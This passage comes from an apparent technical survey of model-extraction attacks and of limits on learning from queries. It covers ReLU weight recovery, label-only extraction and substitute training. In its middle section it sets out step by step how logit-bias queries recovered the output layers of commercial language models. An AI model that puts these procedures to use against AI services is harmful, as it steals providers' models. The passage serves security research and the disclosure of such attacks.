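| 10-20-20-1 | 620 | 2020 | 140,000 | 7 × 10^−12 |
| 80-40-20-1 | 4,020 | 2020 | 370,000 | 1 × 10^−12 |
| 40-20-10-10-1 | 1,110 | 2020 | 230,000 | 7 × 10^−9 |

The 2020 attack used between 24 and about 230 queries per parameter and took less than an hour on the network with 100,480 parameters. It assumed that the student knows the number and size of the layers, may submit any real numbers as inputs, and receives the output at full 64-bit precision. Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov thought that later work could relax these assumptions. The only assumption they considered essential was that the network uses ReLU or another piecewise linear activation function.

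### Faster sign recovery

*Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Canales-Martínez, Chavez-Saab and colleagues, 2023) gives a way to determine the signs without trying every combination. At a critical point of the target neuron, the student makes a small change to the input that affects this neuron as much as possible and the others as little as possible, then makes the opposite change. The ReLU lets the change through only on the active side, so the output usually changes more there. Other neurons sometimes hide the effect, so the student repeats the test at about 200 critical points.

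They tried this on a network that sorts the small color photographs of the CIFAR-10 data set into ten classes. The network has eight hidden layers of 256 neurons and about 1.2 million weights. A computer with 256 cores found all the signs in 32 minutes, whereas the older method would have had to search 2^256 combinations in each layer. But they tested only the recovery of the signs and took the rest of the weights as given, assuming the 2020 attack could supply them.

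That assumption turned out to be wrong for deep networks. *Navigating the Deep* (Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues, 2025) reports that earlier attacks had failed in practice to get beyond the third layer, and traces this to two causes. In deep layers, the student often has too few independent equations to determine the weights. It can also mistake a neuron from a later layer for one in the layer under attack, because deeper neurons sometimes give matching vectors. After correcting for both, Liu and colleagues recovered almost all the weights of networks with eight hidden layers of eight neurons each. The copies had a relative error of at most 0.00036 on 73% of the input space. They describe this as the first complete attack to run in polynomial time, meaning the work grows as a power of the network's size rather than exponentially.

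### When the teacher returns only labels

With labels alone, the student can't measure slopes, and crossing a neuron's boundary usually leaves the label unchanged. The student can only observe the decision boundary, where two logits are equal and the label changes from, say, "dog" to "car".

*Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting* (Carlini, Chávez-Saab et al., 2024) showed that the shape of this decision boundary contains enough information to recover the weights. The decision boundary is flat within a region and changes direction where it crosses the boundary of a neuron. The student follows it by binary search until it changes direction, which happens at a critical point of some neuron. To find that neuron's sign, the student walks along the decision boundary on both sides of the point and measures how far it gets before a neuron in a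 later layer switches. This usually happens sooner on the side where the first neuron is active. For an average neuron, this rule was right at about 96% of points in the second layer of the test network and 82% in the third, so the student took a majority vote over a thousand or more points.

The test network had 935,370 parameters and 832 neurons in four hidden layers. The previous label-only attack had recovered only four neurons. Most of the recovered weights were accurate to 18 bits or more, and all the signs were correct. Finding the weights up to sign took about 16 hours, and finding the signs took about 8.5 hours.

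These figures leave out much of the work a real attacker would have to do. The researchers attacked each layer as if the student already had perfect copies of the earlier ones, and they calculated slopes directly from the network instead of estimating them from queries. They also left out the time needed to work out which of about a million critical points belong to the same neuron, which would take weeks by the simplest method. The experiment shows that each step works, but not how many queries a complete attack would need.

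In *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?*, Ito, Miura and Todo (2025) also objected to the claim of polynomial time, pointing to neurons that are active for almost every input. Such a neuron has hardly any critical points for the student to find, yet its weights affect every later layer, and a single one can stop the label-only attack. In trained networks, the number of queries needed to make some neurons switch grew exponentially with depth. They got around this by recovering the missing weights from bends caused by neurons in the next layer. Their copy matches the teacher whenever the almost-always-active neurons are active, which is the case for almost all inputs.

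*End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (2026) builds on this idea and carries out the whole attack from labels, on networks with four and six hidden layers of width 16. The copies agreed with their teachers on more than 98% of 100,000 random inputs.

### The largest networks so far

Canales-Martínez and colleagues ran the largest experiment in these papers, on 1.2 million weights, but recovered only signs. The label-only attack on 935,370 parameters recovered both weights and signs, but it was given the earlier layers. The largest network that any of these attacks turned into a working copy using queries alone is still the 2020 network of 100,480 parameters. It has a single hidden layer, and almost all its weights are in the first layer, where the student has full control over the inputs.

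Researchers have made less progress on networks without ReLU. The method of Canales-Martínez and colleagues also works for other piecewise linear functions, but not for smooth ones such as the sigmoid, which have no critical points. *Extraction meets Distillation* (2026) adapts the attack to Leaky ReLU, which reduces negative values instead of setting them to zero. Its student recovered 51 to 57 neurons in the deepest hidden layer of a test network, and none when the network used ordinary ReLU. However, the student could use gradients and hidden values that a paying customer would never see. *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting* (2026) cites work on deep networks with other nonlinear functions, which Asselineau and colleagues presented at the Crypto conference in August 2026.

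### The output layer of a language model

Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, recovered exact weights from commercial language models by starting at the other end of the network. A language model turns a prompt p into a list of h numbers, its hidden state g(p). The last layer multiplies this list by a matrix W to get one logit for each of the l tokens in the vocabulary:

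z = W · g(p)

The vocabulary size l is much larger than the hidden dimension h. In Meta's LLaMA models, l is 32,000 and h is between 4,096 and 8,192. The l logits are therefore far from independent. Suppose a model has four tokens, a hidden state of two numbers, a and b, and logits a, b, a + b and 2a − b. For every prompt, the first two logits determine the other two. After two prompts with linearly independent hidden states, the logits for any further prompt are a linear combination of the logits from those two.

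To find the hidden dimension h, the student queries more than h random prompts and writes each returned list of logits as a column of a matrix Q. This matrix equals W·H, where W is the weight matrix of the final layer and the columns of H are the unknown hidden states. The rank of Q, the number of independent columns, is therefore at most h, and in practice it is almost always exactly h. Rounding errors make every column look slightly independent, so the student calculates the singular values of Q, which measure how far the logits spread in each independent direction. They drop sharply after the h-th, and the position of the drop gives h. For an open model with a hidden dimension of 2,048, slightly more than 2,048 complete lists of logits were enough to find h.

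The same calculation gives the output layer W in the form W·G, where G is an unknown h × h matrix. In the small example, the answers to two prompts already form a matrix W·G. The student can't eliminate G by asking more questions of this kind, because multiplying W by G and every hidden state by the inverse of G leaves the logits unchanged.

#### Reconstructing the logits

No commercial service returned a complete list of logits. OpenAI's service returned the log-probabilities of the five most likely tokens and let customers add a bias to the logits of particular tokens. The student adds a large bias to four tokens, which lifts them into the top five alongside the most likely token. Subtracting the known bias from their log-probabilities gives the differences between the original logits. The student repeats this until it has covered the vocabulary. This takes one query for every four logits,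 or 25,000 queries per prompt for a vocabulary of 100,000.

Hiding the log-probabilities would not have stopped the attack. The student can adjust the biases until a token just becomes the most likely, and the bias at that point reveals the logit. This method took 3.7 queries per logit for 18 bits of precision, compared with 0.25 queries for 23 bits when log-probabilities were available. The researchers calculated that its query count is within a factor of two of the minimum possible.

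With OpenAI's permission they ran the attack on five of its models. They recovered the full layer for two of them and estimated the cost for the others:

| Model | Hidden dimension | Cost of finding it | Cost of the output layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
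| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed that all five dimensions were correct and asked the researchers not to publish the last two. Recovering the ada layer took fewer than 20 million queries, and the babbage layer fewer than 40 million. The typical error in a weight was below 0.001 after allowing for the unknown matrix G. The researchers then deleted the weights. OpenAI and Google both changed their services to block the attack or make it more expensive. The researchers had suggested, among other defenses, stopping customers from combining biases with log-probabilities, which would make the attack about ten times as expensive.

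The output layer is a small part of the model. In the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA it has 32,000 × 4,096 weights, about 131 million, or nearly 2% of the total. In the 65-billion-parameter version it has 262 million, or 0.4%. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend the attack past this layer, because the layers before it are not linear. The low rank also applies only to the logits for a single next token. A similar property of whole texts leads to different query bounds.

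### Why sampled text defeats these methods

Carlini and colleagues list several reasons why the attacks on ReLU networks fail on the rest of a language model. The inputs are tokens, so a student can't change a prompt by a millionth to measure a slope. The smallest possible change is to replace, add or remove a whole token, which may change the hidden values by a large amount. Many language models also use smooth functions in place of ReLU. Their attention layers multiply quantities that both depend on the prompt, so the output would not be piecewise linear even with ReLU neurons.

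The student also needs to know the architecture. In the standard attack, it collects critical points until it has found as many distinct neurons as the known width of the layer. The developers of leading language models often publish neither the width nor the number of layers. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption* (2026) works toward removing the need to know the architecture for ReLU networks.

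Precision is an even greater problem. The 2020 attack used 64-bit outputs, and an error of 10^−4 in the second layer could be too large to recover the third. Language models usually calculate with 16 bits or fewer. A student that sees only sampled text has to estimate the probabilities by sending the same prompt many times. After n samples, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n). For a token with a probability of one half, reducing the standard error to 10^−6 takes 250 billion samples, which give the student one probability for one prompt.

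The label-only attack does not need probabilities, but it needs the same label each time it submits the same input. It has to search for inputs where two tokens are equally likely, and sampled tokens are least predictable at those inputs. A service that always returned the most likely token would remove this difficulty, but prompts would still be limited to whole tokens.

Size would be an obstacle even without these problems. At 30 queries per parameter, the rate for the largest network copied in 2020, a model with 7 billion parameters would take 210 billion queries to copy. That is about 1,400 times the 151 million exchanges that Anthropic attributed to Alibaba. But the 210 billion estimate extrapolates from one method and is not a lower bound. A rival also doesn't need the weights if it can get similar behavior by training its own network on the teacher's answers.

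## Training a substitute classifier on the teacher's answers

Security researchers call a student trained on the teacher's answers a substitute or surrogate model. If the teacher is a classifier, the attacker proceeds as follows:

1. Choose a set of inputs. They may come from a public collection, from data similar to the teacher's own, or from a program that invents them.
2. Send each input to the teacher and store the answer, either a label or the probability of each class.
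3. Train a network on these pairs as if the teacher's answers were correct.
4. Test the student on new inputs to measure its accuracy and its fidelity.

An attacker can train a substitute classifier without knowing the teacher's architecture or measuring any slopes, so the method also works on networks too large for weight recovery.

Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz introduced a well-known version, Knockoff Nets, in 2019. According to *Extraction of Complex DNN Models* (2019), their attacker doesn't know the teacher's architecture, training data or purpose, or what its classes mean. The attacker sends photographs from ImageNet, a large public collection, and receives the full list of probabilities for each. The student is a network already trained on other images. *Efficient Defense Against Model Stealing Attacks on Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023) puts the number of queries in the thousands.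 *Privacy Inference Attacks and Defenses in Cloud-based Deep Neural Network* (2021) reports that, in later tests, the attack performed well if both the teacher and the student started from pretrained networks.

### A curve of accuracy against queries

Krishna, Tomar and colleagues (2019) showed in *Thieves on Sesame Street! Model Extraction of BERT-based APIs* that the inputs don't have to make sense. Their teachers were versions of BERT, Google's pretrained language model, trained further for particular tasks, and their students also started from BERT. One teacher judged whether a film review was positive or negative, and the attacker sent it strings of random words. One query began "cent 1977, preparation (120 remote Program finance", which the teacher rated as negative with a probability of 77%. After 67,349 such queries, at an estimated cost of $62, the student was right on 90.1% of real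 reviews, compared with 93.1% for the teacher, and the two agreed on 92.8%.

A harder task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. The teacher was right on 85.8% of the test pairs. The students' accuracy depended on the number and type of queries:

| Queries | Random words | Wikipedia text |
|---|---|---|
| 39,000 | 59.1% | 68.0% |
| 79,000 | 70.6% | 71.6% |
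| 196,000 | 75.7% | 75.9% |
| 393,000 | 76.3% | 77.8% |
| 785,000 | 77.5% | 78.9% |
| 2.0 million | 78.5% | 79.7% |
| 3.9 million | 77.6% | 79.3% |

Both columns level off at least six points below the teacher, and the last doubling of the budget brought no improvement. At 393,000 queries, the students agreed with the teacher on 80.4% and 82.2% of the test pairs. On a third task, answering yes-or-no questions about a paragraph, Krishna and colleagues found that fidelity rose from 72.5% with 9,427 queries to 84.7% with 50 times as many.

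Each of these figures shows that a certain number of queries was enough for one teacher, one source of inputs and one way of training the student. An upper-bound theorem covers every teacher in a class, but a measured curve may look quite different for another teacher. The curve doesn't give a lower bound either, because a better attack may need fewer queries. For example, when Krishna and colleagues started the student from a stronger pretrained model than BERT, its score on a question-answering task rose from 86.1 to 89.2 out of 100 with the same queries.

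High fidelity on one type of input also doesn't guarantee high fidelity on another. The BERT student for question answering, which was trained on Wikipedia paragraphs with scrambled questions, matched its teacher with a score of 86.6 on real questions but only 59.2 on new scrambled ones. This is probably because a teacher's answers to nonsense are partly due to chance. Krishna and colleagues trained five teachers that differed only in their random starting conditions, and these matched one another with a score of 90.4 on real questions and 53.0 on scrambled ones.

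### Why some attacks need millions of queries

*Data-Free Model Extraction* (Truong, Walls and colleagues, 2020) shows how to copy image classifiers without collecting any images. A generator network turns random noise into pictures, which the teacher and the student both classify. The attacker trains the student to reduce the difference between the two answers and the generator to increase it, so the generator keeps producing pictures from which the student can still learn. To train the generator, the attacker makes extra queries on slightly altered pictures and estimates how the teacher's output changes with the pixels.

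The attack took 2 million queries for a classifier of house numbers. The student was right on 95.2% of the test images and the teacher on 96.2%. For a classifier of CIFAR-10 photographs, the attack took 20 million queries, and the student reached 88.1% accuracy against the teacher's 95.5%. These accuracies imply that the student and teacher agreed on between 91.4% and 99.0% of the house-number test images and between 83.6% and 92.6% of the test photographs. The query counts exclude any queries used to tune the attack's settings.

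| Attack | Teacher's task | Inputs | Student starts from | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knockoff Nets | Several types of photograph | ImageNet photographs | Pretrained image network | Thousands |
| Krishna and colleagues | Film reviews | Random words or Wikipedia text | BERT | 67,349 |
| Krishna and colleagues | Sentence pairs | Random words or Wikipedia text | BERT | 392,702 |
| Truong and colleagues | House numbers | Generated images | Random weights | 2 million |
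| Truong and colleagues | CIFAR-10 photographs | Generated images | Random weights | 20 million |

The tasks differ, so the table does not compare the methods fairly. But other experiments changed one factor at a time, and they suggest that the inputs are the main reason for the gap. Truong and colleagues also attacked their CIFAR-10 teacher with existing images. With photographs from CIFAR-100, a similar collection with different classes, the student reached 93.5%, better than the generator achieved with 20 million queries. With pictures of house numbers it reached at most 66.6%, and with handwritten digits 37.2%. *Beyond Labeling Oracles* found that CIFAR-100 photographs could be enough within 50,000 queries, which is the size of the teacher's training set and 400 times fewer than the generator used.

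Training the generator took only 29% of the queries, so it explains little of the difference. Task difficulty matters more. On house numbers, a student trained only on random noise still reached 84%.

The student's starting point also matters. When Krishna and colleagues trained a small network from scratch on the scrambled Wikipedia questions, it scored 54.0, compared with 86.1 for the student that started from BERT. The small network scored 70.3 after training on the teacher's answers to real questions, so it was capable of more. A student already pretrained on language apparently needs the queries only to learn the task.

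Later data-free methods aim to use fewer queries. *CaBaGe* (2024) describes one, IDEAL, that sends the teacher only the generated images on which the student is most confident. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) lists another that reuses images near the decision boundary.

### What the attacker already has

*Beyond Labeling Oracles* examined the role of the attacker's data. Its attackers received a random part of the teacher's training set without the labels, sent those inputs to the teacher, and trained a student on the answers. They used no strategy for choosing queries.

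With 10% of the CIFAR-10 training images, the student classified 79.2% of the test images correctly. With half of them, it reached 92.1%, compared with 95.5% for the teacher. On the sentence-pair task, the student reached 77.9% with a tenth of the training set and 81.9% with half, compared with 83.6% for the teacher. A tenth of that set is about 39,000 pairs. Krishna and colleagues had used ten times as many queries, made from Wikipedia text, on a teacher of the same size, and their student reached at most 76.3%.

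The researchers then trained the same students on the true labels instead of the teacher's answers and got similar results. The teacher's full probabilities improved accuracy by about 4 points when the attacker had little data, but the benefit disappeared with more data. They concluded that the teacher mainly provides labels for an attacker who has suitable inputs. For an attacker who already held half the training set, extra queries from other sources added at most 1.4 points on CIFAR-10 and 0.6 on sentence pairs. They also repeated the Knockoff Nets attack on three of its datasets, and query strategy again mattered less than access to suitable data.

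Another experiment tested why unrelated inputs help. In it, the teacher returned plausible but false answers whenever its confidence fell below a threshold. Students that relied on unrelated images then did about as well as students without those images, or worse. The change had less effect on nonsense text because the teacher was often confident about it. Random sentences share many words with real ones, whereas random pixels look nothing like a photograph. Using the change as a defense would make the teacher itself less accurate. At a confidence threshold of 75%, the CIFAR-10 teacher's accuracy fell from 95.5% to 91.4%.

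If the teacher only supplies labels, querying it has to compete on price with hiring people to label. *Beyond Labeling Oracles* estimates that human labels for the 60,000 CIFAR-10 images would cost $2,000 to $2,400. Twenty million queries cost less than the higher figure only if each query costs less than $0.00012. At the Amazon price of $0.0001 that Tramèr and colleagues paid, they would cost $2,000, so the attacker would save little or nothing.

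This argument has limits. The experiments measured accuracy, and true labels are less useful to an attacker who wants fidelity. Photographs of cars and cats are also cheap to collect and easy to label, and the researchers note that the balance changes for medical data, which takes expensive equipment to acquire. Still, a published query count means little without a description of the attacker's data. *Beyond Labeling Oracles* lists many earlier attacks that assumed data similar to the teacher's. *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity* (2026) makes the same assumption, using Knockoff Nets and giving its attacker 20% of each dataset.

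### Model Recovery Complexity

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *MER-Inspector*, tried to calculate how easily a teacher can be copied without running any particular attack. They used an approximation known as the neural tangent kernel. In a very wide network, training changes each weight so little that the output is almost a linear function of the changes:

f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + (θ − θ₀) · ∇f(x; θ₀)

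θ₀ is the weights before training, θ is the weights after it, and ∇f is the slope of the output with respect to each weight. Training then amounts to fitting a linear model with these slopes as its features. The kernel measures how similar two inputs are by multiplying their slopes weight by weight and summing the products. The matrix Θ contains these values for all pairs among the N queried inputs and for all K classes.

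Let Δ be the list of changes that training made to the teacher's outputs on those inputs. Zhang and colleagues define Model Recovery Complexity as

MRC = Δᵀ Θ⁻¹ Δ

In the linear approximation, this is the squared length of the smallest weight change that reproduces the teacher's answers on all N inputs. A teacher with a low MRC should therefore be easier to copy. Their theorem says that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the student and teacher disagree on at most this share of inputs:

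m(γ) + 4K · MRC · √Tr(Θ) / (γN) + 3 · √(ln(2M₀/δ) / (2N))

The margin γ can be any positive number. The first term, m(γ), is the share of queried inputs on which the student's score for the teacher's label is at most γ above its highest score for any other label. Tr(Θ) is the sum of the diagonal entries of Θ, and M₀ is a whole number that grows with γ√N. With 1,000 queries and 95% confidence, the last term alone is at least 0.13.

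The theorem is an upper bound for one type of student. It assumes that both networks are very wide and that the student has the same architecture and initial weights as the teacher. It also assumes that the attacker has all the teacher's training inputs and sees full probabilities, and that the student fits the teacher's answers perfectly. The proof also appears to omit a square root, because it derives MRC as the square of a length and then uses it as the length itself. The second term should therefore contain √MRC, which is larger than MRC when MRC is below 1, as it is in all of Zhang and colleagues' measurements. The error makes the bound look tighter than it is, but it doesn't change which of two teachers has the higher MRC.

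Zhang and colleagues considered the full bound impractical to calculate and used MRC only to rank teachers. They estimated MRC from 400 images or fewer because computing the matrix for all of CIFAR-10 would take over 1,000 GPU hours. They trained 16 teachers on each of five image datasets and copied each teacher with a student of the same architecture, using all the training images as queries. Fidelity ranged from 72% to 90% on CIFAR-10 and from 41% to 74% on the harder CIFAR-100. No CIFAR-10 student classified more than 89.3% of the test images correctly, although *Beyond Labeling Oracles* reached 92.1% with half as many queries. The design and training of the networks can evidently matter as much as the number of queries.

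They then trained a small network to predict which of two teachers the attack had copied more faithfully, a task where guessing would be right half the time.

| Information used | Same family of architectures | Different families | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| MRC | 88.9% | 55.4% | 70.4% |
| Teacher's accuracy | 53.7% | 89.8% | 85.0% |
| Both | 79.6% | 93.0% | 89.6% |

MRC was useful for comparing similar networks, though that result rests on only 54 test pairs. Across all pairs, the teacher's accuracy was a better predictor, with more accurate teachers generally easier to copy. When the attacker had to use CIFAR-100 photographs to copy a CIFAR-10 teacher, MRC alone was right for 55.0% of all pairs, compared with 88.3% for the teacher's accuracy. With 20,000 queries chosen by active learning, MRC was right for 52.5%, hardly better than guessing.

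The teacher's number of weights also did not reliably predict how well a substitute would copy it, though it largely determines how many queries it takes to recover the weights exactly. Zhang and colleagues found no clear relationship between a teacher's size and the fidelity of its copy on CIFAR-10. In *Beyond Labeling Oracles*, the attack worked about equally well on three CIFAR-10 teachers of different sizes.

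## Functions that no feasible number of queries reveals

Substitute training works because a classifier's answers follow patterns that a student can learn from examples. Cryptographers build functions with no such visible patterns. *How to Construct Random Functions* (Goldreich, Goldwasser and Micali, 1986) quotes a challenge by Alan Turing, who had put a small program on a computer in Manchester. The program answered any sixteen-digit number with another number, and Turing defied anyone to learn enough from its replies to predict a new one. The paper shows how to build such programs, given one unproven assumption.

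A pseudorandom function belongs to a family in which a secret k-bit key identifies each member. Anyone with the key can compute the function quickly. Without the key, no efficient algorithm can distinguish it from a function with random outputs, even if the algorithm chooses the inputs. "Efficient" means that the running time grows at most as a power of k.

Goldreich and colleagues also describe this condition as an exam. The student queries any inputs it likes and then picks a new one. It receives the function's value at that input and a random number, in random order. No efficient student can tell which is which with a probability noticeably above one half. If the function gives yes-or-no answers, an efficient student's fidelity on new inputs is therefore not noticeably better than chance.

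The construction starts from a generator G, which stretches k random bits into 2k bits that no efficient test can distinguish from random ones. The key is the string at the top of a binary tree. Applying G to the string at any node gives two halves, one for the left branch and one for the right. The input determines the route down the tree (0 for left, 1 for right), and the string at the end is the output. With 128-bit keys and inputs, the tree has 2^128 endpoints, but reaching one takes only 128 applications of G.

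The proof, which Goldreich and colleagues had already given in a 1983 memo, compares k + 1 versions of the tree. Version i has truly random strings at level i and uses G only below that level. Version 0 is the real function, and version k is a completely random one. Suppose an efficient test answered "random" more often for one of these two than the other, by a margin δ. Its rate of answering "random" would then differ by at least δ/k between some pair of neighboring versions. Those two versions differ only in whether the strings at one level come from G or are truly random, so the test could also be used to distinguish G's output from truly random strings, which contradicts the assumption about G.

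Such a generator exists if and only if one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but hard to invert. Nobody has proved that they do. According to Bogdanov and Rosen's survey *Pseudorandom Functions*, a proof would also have to show that P ≠ NP, a well-known open problem in computer science. Nearly all of modern cryptography relies on the assumption that one-way functions exist.

### Enough information, too much computation

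Bogdanov and Rosen note that the number of examples needed to identify a pseudorandom function is only proportional to the length of its key. A 128-bit key requires at least 128 yes-or-no answers, by the counting bound. If each wrong key matches each answer half the time, 148 answers leave about one chance in a million that any wrong key fits them all. A student with unlimited computing power could then find the right key by trying every one, but at a trillion keys per second this would take about 10^19 years.

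The query complexity in the strict sense is therefore very small. The obstacle is the computation, and more queries don't help a student model that can't do it.

Parity functions show how much these two quantities can differ. A parity function has a secret subset of its d input bits and returns 1 if an odd number of the bits in that subset are 1, and 0 otherwise. If the subset consists of the first and third of four bits, the input 1011 gives 0 and the input 1001 gives 1. Each example gives a linear equation in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0. Slightly more than d random examples are usually enough to find the subset by Gaussian elimination, the standard method for solving linear equations. A student that chooses its inputs needs d queries, each with a single 1.

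In noisy parity, the teacher flips each label with a fixed probability, say 10%. This has little effect on the amount of data needed. Each label carries 0.53 bits of information, so identifying a parity on 1,000 bits takes at least about 1,900 examples, and not many more random examples are enough in principle. But a few wrong equations ruin Gaussian elimination, and nobody knows an efficient way to find which subset of the bits defines the parity from random examples. There are 2^1000 subsets, too many to try one by one. Noisy parities can also be written as hidden Markov models, a simple kind of text generator, so the problem also affects models that generate text.

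Noisy parity becomes easy again if the student can choose the inputs and the noise is new each time. The student sends each of the 1,000 inputs that contain a single 1 to the model 15 times and takes the majority answer for each input. These 15,000 queries recover the whole subset with about 97% probability.

Even without noise, some learning methods cannot feasibly learn parity. In the statistical-query model, the student cannot see individual examples and can only request averages over them, each of which may be off by up to a tolerance τ. *Hardness of Noise-Free Learning for Two-Hidden-Layer Neural Networks* (Chen, Gollakota and colleagues, 2022) uses a theorem that learning a parity on d bits this way takes on the order of 2^d·τ² queries. For 100 bits and a tolerance of 0.001, that is about 10^24. Gaussian elimination solves the same problem with little more than 100 individual examples.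 The statistical-query bound applies to noisy gradient descent, a relative of the methods that engineers use to train neural networks, but it does not determine how much data a better algorithm would need.

### Boolean formulas and small neural networks

Deterministic finite automata, simple machines that read a string one symbol at a time, are one class of functions that is hard to learn from random examples but easy to learn with chosen queries. Angluin and Kharitonov (1991), in *When Won't Membership Queries Help?*, looked for classes where choosing the inputs makes no difference.

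The proof starts from encryption systems that withstand chosen-ciphertext attacks. An attacker can have any messages decrypted before receiving a new encrypted bit, and still can't guess that bit noticeably better than chance. If the decryption program is the teacher, each membership query is a request to decrypt something, and a student that predicted new labels correctly three times out of four would break the encryption. Any class of functions that can express decryption is therefore hard to learn, even with chosen queries. If factoring certain large numbers is hard, this covers Boolean formulas, context-free grammars, and threshold circuits with a fixed number of layers, whose gates are half-spaces.

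For formulas that are an OR of several ANDs, Angluin and Kharitonov proved a weaker result. Roughly, either an efficient student can learn these formulas without choosing its inputs, or no efficient student can learn them even by choosing inputs. The proof uses a modified teacher that returns 0 unless the input carries a valid digital signature. The student can't forge signatures, so its queries about new inputs all return 0 and it learns nothing from them.

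Chen and colleagues extended results of this kind to ReLU networks, whose inputs are real numbers. Their main theorems apply to networks with two hidden layers and cover only random examples and statistical queries. A separate theorem covers chosen queries but applies to deeper networks. The teacher in that theorem rounds each input to 0 or 1 and then applies a pseudorandom function. Because a ReLU network can't jump from one value to another, the rounding is incomplete for some inputs, and an extra term forces the output to zero there.

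As a result, the output depends on the key only through the pseudorandom function's value at the rounded input. A student that measures slopes would find the bends that the rounding produces, but would learn no more about the key than the function's own outputs reveal. Six hidden layers are enough for this construction under the decisional Diffie–Hellman assumption, which is standard in cryptography. The theorem doesn't contradict the successful attacks on deep networks, because it only shows that some networks in the class are hard to copy.

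Chen and colleagues cite an efficient algorithm that learns any ReLU network with one hidden layer from chosen queries. It is unclear whether networks with between one and six layers can also be learned efficiently from queries. If the learner has only random examples, a small amount of noise makes even a network with one hidden layer hard to learn, according to *On the Hardness of Learning One Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (2024).

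| Teachers that are hard to learn | What the student may use | Unproven assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Boolean formulas and constant-depth threshold circuits | Chosen queries | Factoring certain numbers is hard |
| ReLU networks with six hidden layers | Chosen queries | Decisional Diffie–Hellman |
| ReLU networks with two hidden layers | Random examples | Learning with rounding is hard |
| ReLU networks with two hidden layers | Statistical queries | None |
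| ReLU networks with one hidden layer and noisy outputs | Random examples | Continuous learning with errors is hard |

Only the results in the first two rows would help a provider whose customers can write their own prompts. The result that needs no unproven assumption applies to the weakest form of access.

### The entropy of a decision boundary

*Query Complexity of Adversarial Attacks* (Głuch and Urbanke, 2021) proves a lower bound on the number of queries an attacker needs, whatever its computing power. The attacker tries to make a classifier mislabel inputs by changing them slightly. It knows the task, the correct labels and the learning algorithm, but not the training examples or any random choices made during training. It succeeds if it causes at least half as many errors as an attacker who knows the classifier completely.

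The proof is another counting argument. Call a rule for changing every input a plan, and let P be the largest share of the possible trained classifiers against which any single plan works. After q yes-or-no answers, the attacker can end up with at most 2^q different plans. To succeed with probability 1 − κ, it therefore needs

q ≥ log₂((1 − κ) / P)

queries. If every plan works against at most one classifier in a million, a 99% chance of success takes at least 20 queries. The bound is high when training can produce many different decision boundaries, which Głuch and Urbanke describe as high entropy.

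A clear example is a classifier that gives each input the label of the nearest training example. On a simple task with two parallel lines of points, an attack needs a number of queries proportional to the number of training examples to cause close to the maximum number of errors, because knowing the boundary in one place gives little information about it elsewhere. If the boundary is a straight line instead, two binary searches are enough to locate it, regardless of the number of training examples.

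This goal differs from copying. Głuch and Urbanke also discuss a network with 500-dimensional inputs whose estimated error rate was about 10^−20, although small changes to the inputs could make it fail on about half of them. Their attacker already knows the correct labels. A student that returned those labels would agree with the network on almost every input without making any queries, but this would not reveal where the network's mistakes were. The bound applies to the number of queries needed to find those mistakes, which a rival that wants the teacher's abilities does not need to reproduce.

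### Could a language model be this hard to copy?

None of these theorems is about language models. To use one, a provider would have to show that copying its model is at least as hard as learning one of these functions.

Some language models are plausibly this hard to copy. Six hidden layers are enough to compute a pseudorandom function, and large language models have many more. A provider could also give its model a secret key and a program that uses it. If the cryptographic assumption holds, no rival could then learn to predict the keyed replies from any feasible number of queries. No efficient method can therefore copy every possible language model, so any theorem that guarantees efficient copying must exclude some teachers.

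A useful ability might also be hard to learn even if nobody designed it to be, because a final answer can depend on a long calculation that the student never sees. With parity functions, the examples may contain all the necessary information while common training methods make no progress, although training on written steps can make such a function much easier to learn. This is the best argument that an ability could be hard to distill from final answers alone.

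The case against query complexity as a bound on distillation is stronger for the abilities that rivals usually want. A student can fail to learn a keyed function and still learn everything else. Pseudorandom functions are hard to learn because every key is equally likely and nothing outside the teacher gives any hint of which one it uses. Whether a proof is valid or a program works does not depend on the provider's secrets, so a rival can check many such answers, learn from other sources, and start with a pretrained model that already has part of the ability.

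No efficient training process could have taught the teacher a pseudorandom function from examples alone, so the abilities it did learn from examples can't be of this kind. They may still be hard to learn from the teacher's answers, because the teacher may have learned them from worked solutions, or by trial and error with far more computing power than the rival has.

A provider could make exact copying infeasible without protecting any of its model's abilities. It could replace the random draws in text generation with the output of a pseudorandom function applied to the prompt, so that the same prompt always gets the same reply. Where many replies are plausible, no student with feasible computing resources can predict which one the teacher will give to a new prompt, so the student cannot achieve functional equivalence.

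Yet distillation on a set of distinct prompts would work as well as before. If students trained on these replies did noticeably worse on some test than students trained on ordinary random samples, training and testing a student would efficiently distinguish the pseudorandom function from a random one, which is impossible by definition. A proof that a model's exact outputs are infeasible to copy therefore does not rule out efficient transfer of everything the model can do.

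## Query bounds for models that generate text

The theorems closest to language models exclude such keyed functions by limiting the teacher's rank, which measures how much information about the beginning of a text is needed to predict the rest. They build on an older algorithm for learning machines that output only yes or no.

### From automata to random text

Dana Angluin published that algorithm, L*, in 1987. It copies deterministic finite automata. As an automaton reads a string, it moves between a fixed number of states, and it accepts or rejects the string at the end. The student can't see the states, but two beginnings that lead to the same state get the same answers whatever follows them. It therefore fills in a table with a row for each beginning and a column for each ending. If the automaton accepts strings in which the number of 1s is a multiple of three, part of the table looks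 like this:

| Beginning | Nothing added | 1 added | 11 added |
|---|---|---|---|
| (empty) | accept | reject | reject |
| 1 | reject | reject | accept |
| 11 | reject | accept | reject |
| 111 | accept | reject | reject |

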